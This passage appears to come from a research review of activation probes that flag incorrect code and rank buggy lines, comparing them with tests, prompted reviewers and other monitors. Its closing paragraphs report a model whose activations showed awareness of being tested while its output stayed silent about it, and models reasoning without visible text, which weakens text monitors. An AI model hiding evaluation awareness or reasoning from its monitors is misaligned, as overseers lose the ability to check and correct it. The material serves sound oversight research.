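| Linear probe | 27.9 | 15.6 | 55.7 |
| Bug Attention Probe | 33.4 | 24.6 | 58.3 |

The Bug Attention Probe has the best score in every column, but its top-ranked line is wrong for two thirds of the original bugs and three quarters of the newer ones. On the newer bugs, it leads the best prompted model by about 14 methods when only the top line counts and two when the top five count. Every approach was close to random on methods of 60 lines or more.

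Across eight collections of bugs in Java, Python and C, the probe's first guess was right 35% of the time on average, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. The probe did best on syntax errors in Python and Java, at about 57%, but a compiler or parser finds those without a language model. An older attention-based probe did better on two collections of small logical mistakes, scoring 26% and 34% compared with the newer probe's 24% and 29%.

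These bugs came from existing projects, students' programs and artificial examples, so the results show that Llama's activations can help locate bugs in code that Llama didn't write. Gros and Devanbu used bugs that language models had written, and when Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had written the code, the larger probe read that model's own activations.

Klassert suggests a two-stage workflow in which one probe flags risky programs and another ranks the lines in them. The base rate affects both stages. In the example with 50 wrong programs, the first probe flags 120 programs, of which 25 are wrong. If the second probe ranks a faulty line among its top three in 81% of those 25, as in Klassert's best setting, it directs the developer to a bug in about 20 programs. In the 95 correct programs, it directs the developer to lines with nothing wrong.

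### The cost of a probe and the cost of tests

A probe needs little extra computation if the software records the hidden states while the model writes the code. Asking for a review means waiting for the model to generate more text. Measuring agreement requires more programs, although the model can generate them in parallel.

The correctness direction is also quick to set up. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues needed an average of 3.75 seconds to fit one and choose its layer, whereas reproducing RankEF took 162 hours on a GPU and 10 hours of running code. Scoring with the direction was slower, taking 0.4 seconds per task compared with RankEF's 0.2. They estimated that RankEF would have to rank programs for about three million tasks before its faster scoring made up for its training time. But a trained RankEF can rank programs from any code model, while a direction works only for the model whose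 hidden states were used to fit it.

Retraining may take more work over time than the first setup, because each new model needs its own probe and a fresh calibration check. If the labels come from tests, the team must also run those tests on the new training programs, which number a few dozen pairs for a direction and thousands for OPENIA or AUTOPROBE.

Running good tests, when they exist, is usually better than relying on a probe. A failed test gives the developer an input and a wrong result, while a probe gives only a score. But tests can be slow. For their RepoCod tasks, Gros and Devanbu chose problems whose tests finished in about three minutes, so testing ten attempts one after another would take about half an hour. A probe is more useful when tests are slow or missing, and a low score could prompt a developer to write a test.

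Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also suggest flagging a change to a project if the new version scores lower than the previous one, and using the scores to decide which tests to run first. However, their experiments compare separate attempts at a task, not successive versions of a program. The follow-up study's single-fault results suggest that a direction for one kind of comparison may not work for the other.

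A low score could also trigger an automatic repair. Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues compared five uncertainty measures for deciding when a code model should correct its program in *When Uncertainty Isn’t Enough*. One was a semantic entropy probe, which predicts from hidden states how much a model's answers would differ in meaning. The best of the five was the model's probability of "True" over several samples, which doesn't require access to hidden states.

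### Reviewing code from closed models

Wiryadi proposes an open reviewer model for coding agents whose hidden states are not public. The reviewer would check each piece of code after the agent writes it. The five models in the study have up to 33 billion parameters, and each fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, but their probes still lack a threshold for unfamiliar flaws.

Smaller models may be enough to review code. With Llama 3.2 1B, the Bug Attention Probe used about 6 GB of memory and found the right line for 28.2% of the original Defects4J bugs, slightly more than the prompted 70-billion-parameter models. For lines written by GPT-4o, a probe on Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.78 for a probe on the 7-billion-parameter model.

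Gros and Devanbu note that such a small model could solve almost none of the tasks itself, which they find encouraging for the oversight of more capable models. Since the model could solve so few tasks, the probe is unlikely to work by comparing the program with the model's own solution. It may instead respond to features of the code or task that often accompany mistakes. This explanation fits the probe's weak results on unfamiliar benchmarks, where its AUCs for GPT-4o's lines were only 0.55 to 0.67.

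Companies can probe their own closed models directly. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published designs that month for probes suitable for everyday use, though these look for misuse rather than bugs. Using a comparably capable language model as a monitor could double the cost of running a service, whereas a probe adds almost nothing, and combining the two reduced both cost and errors. A similar arrangement for code could probe every program and reserve test runs or long reviews for those with low scores.

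Other monitors produce text instead of a score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. A description could in principle give a developer more information about a suspected bug than a score does, but the audit looked for safety problems, not coding mistakes.

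Developers also have a growing reason to monitor activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read in the text. OpenAI has reported a similar decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.
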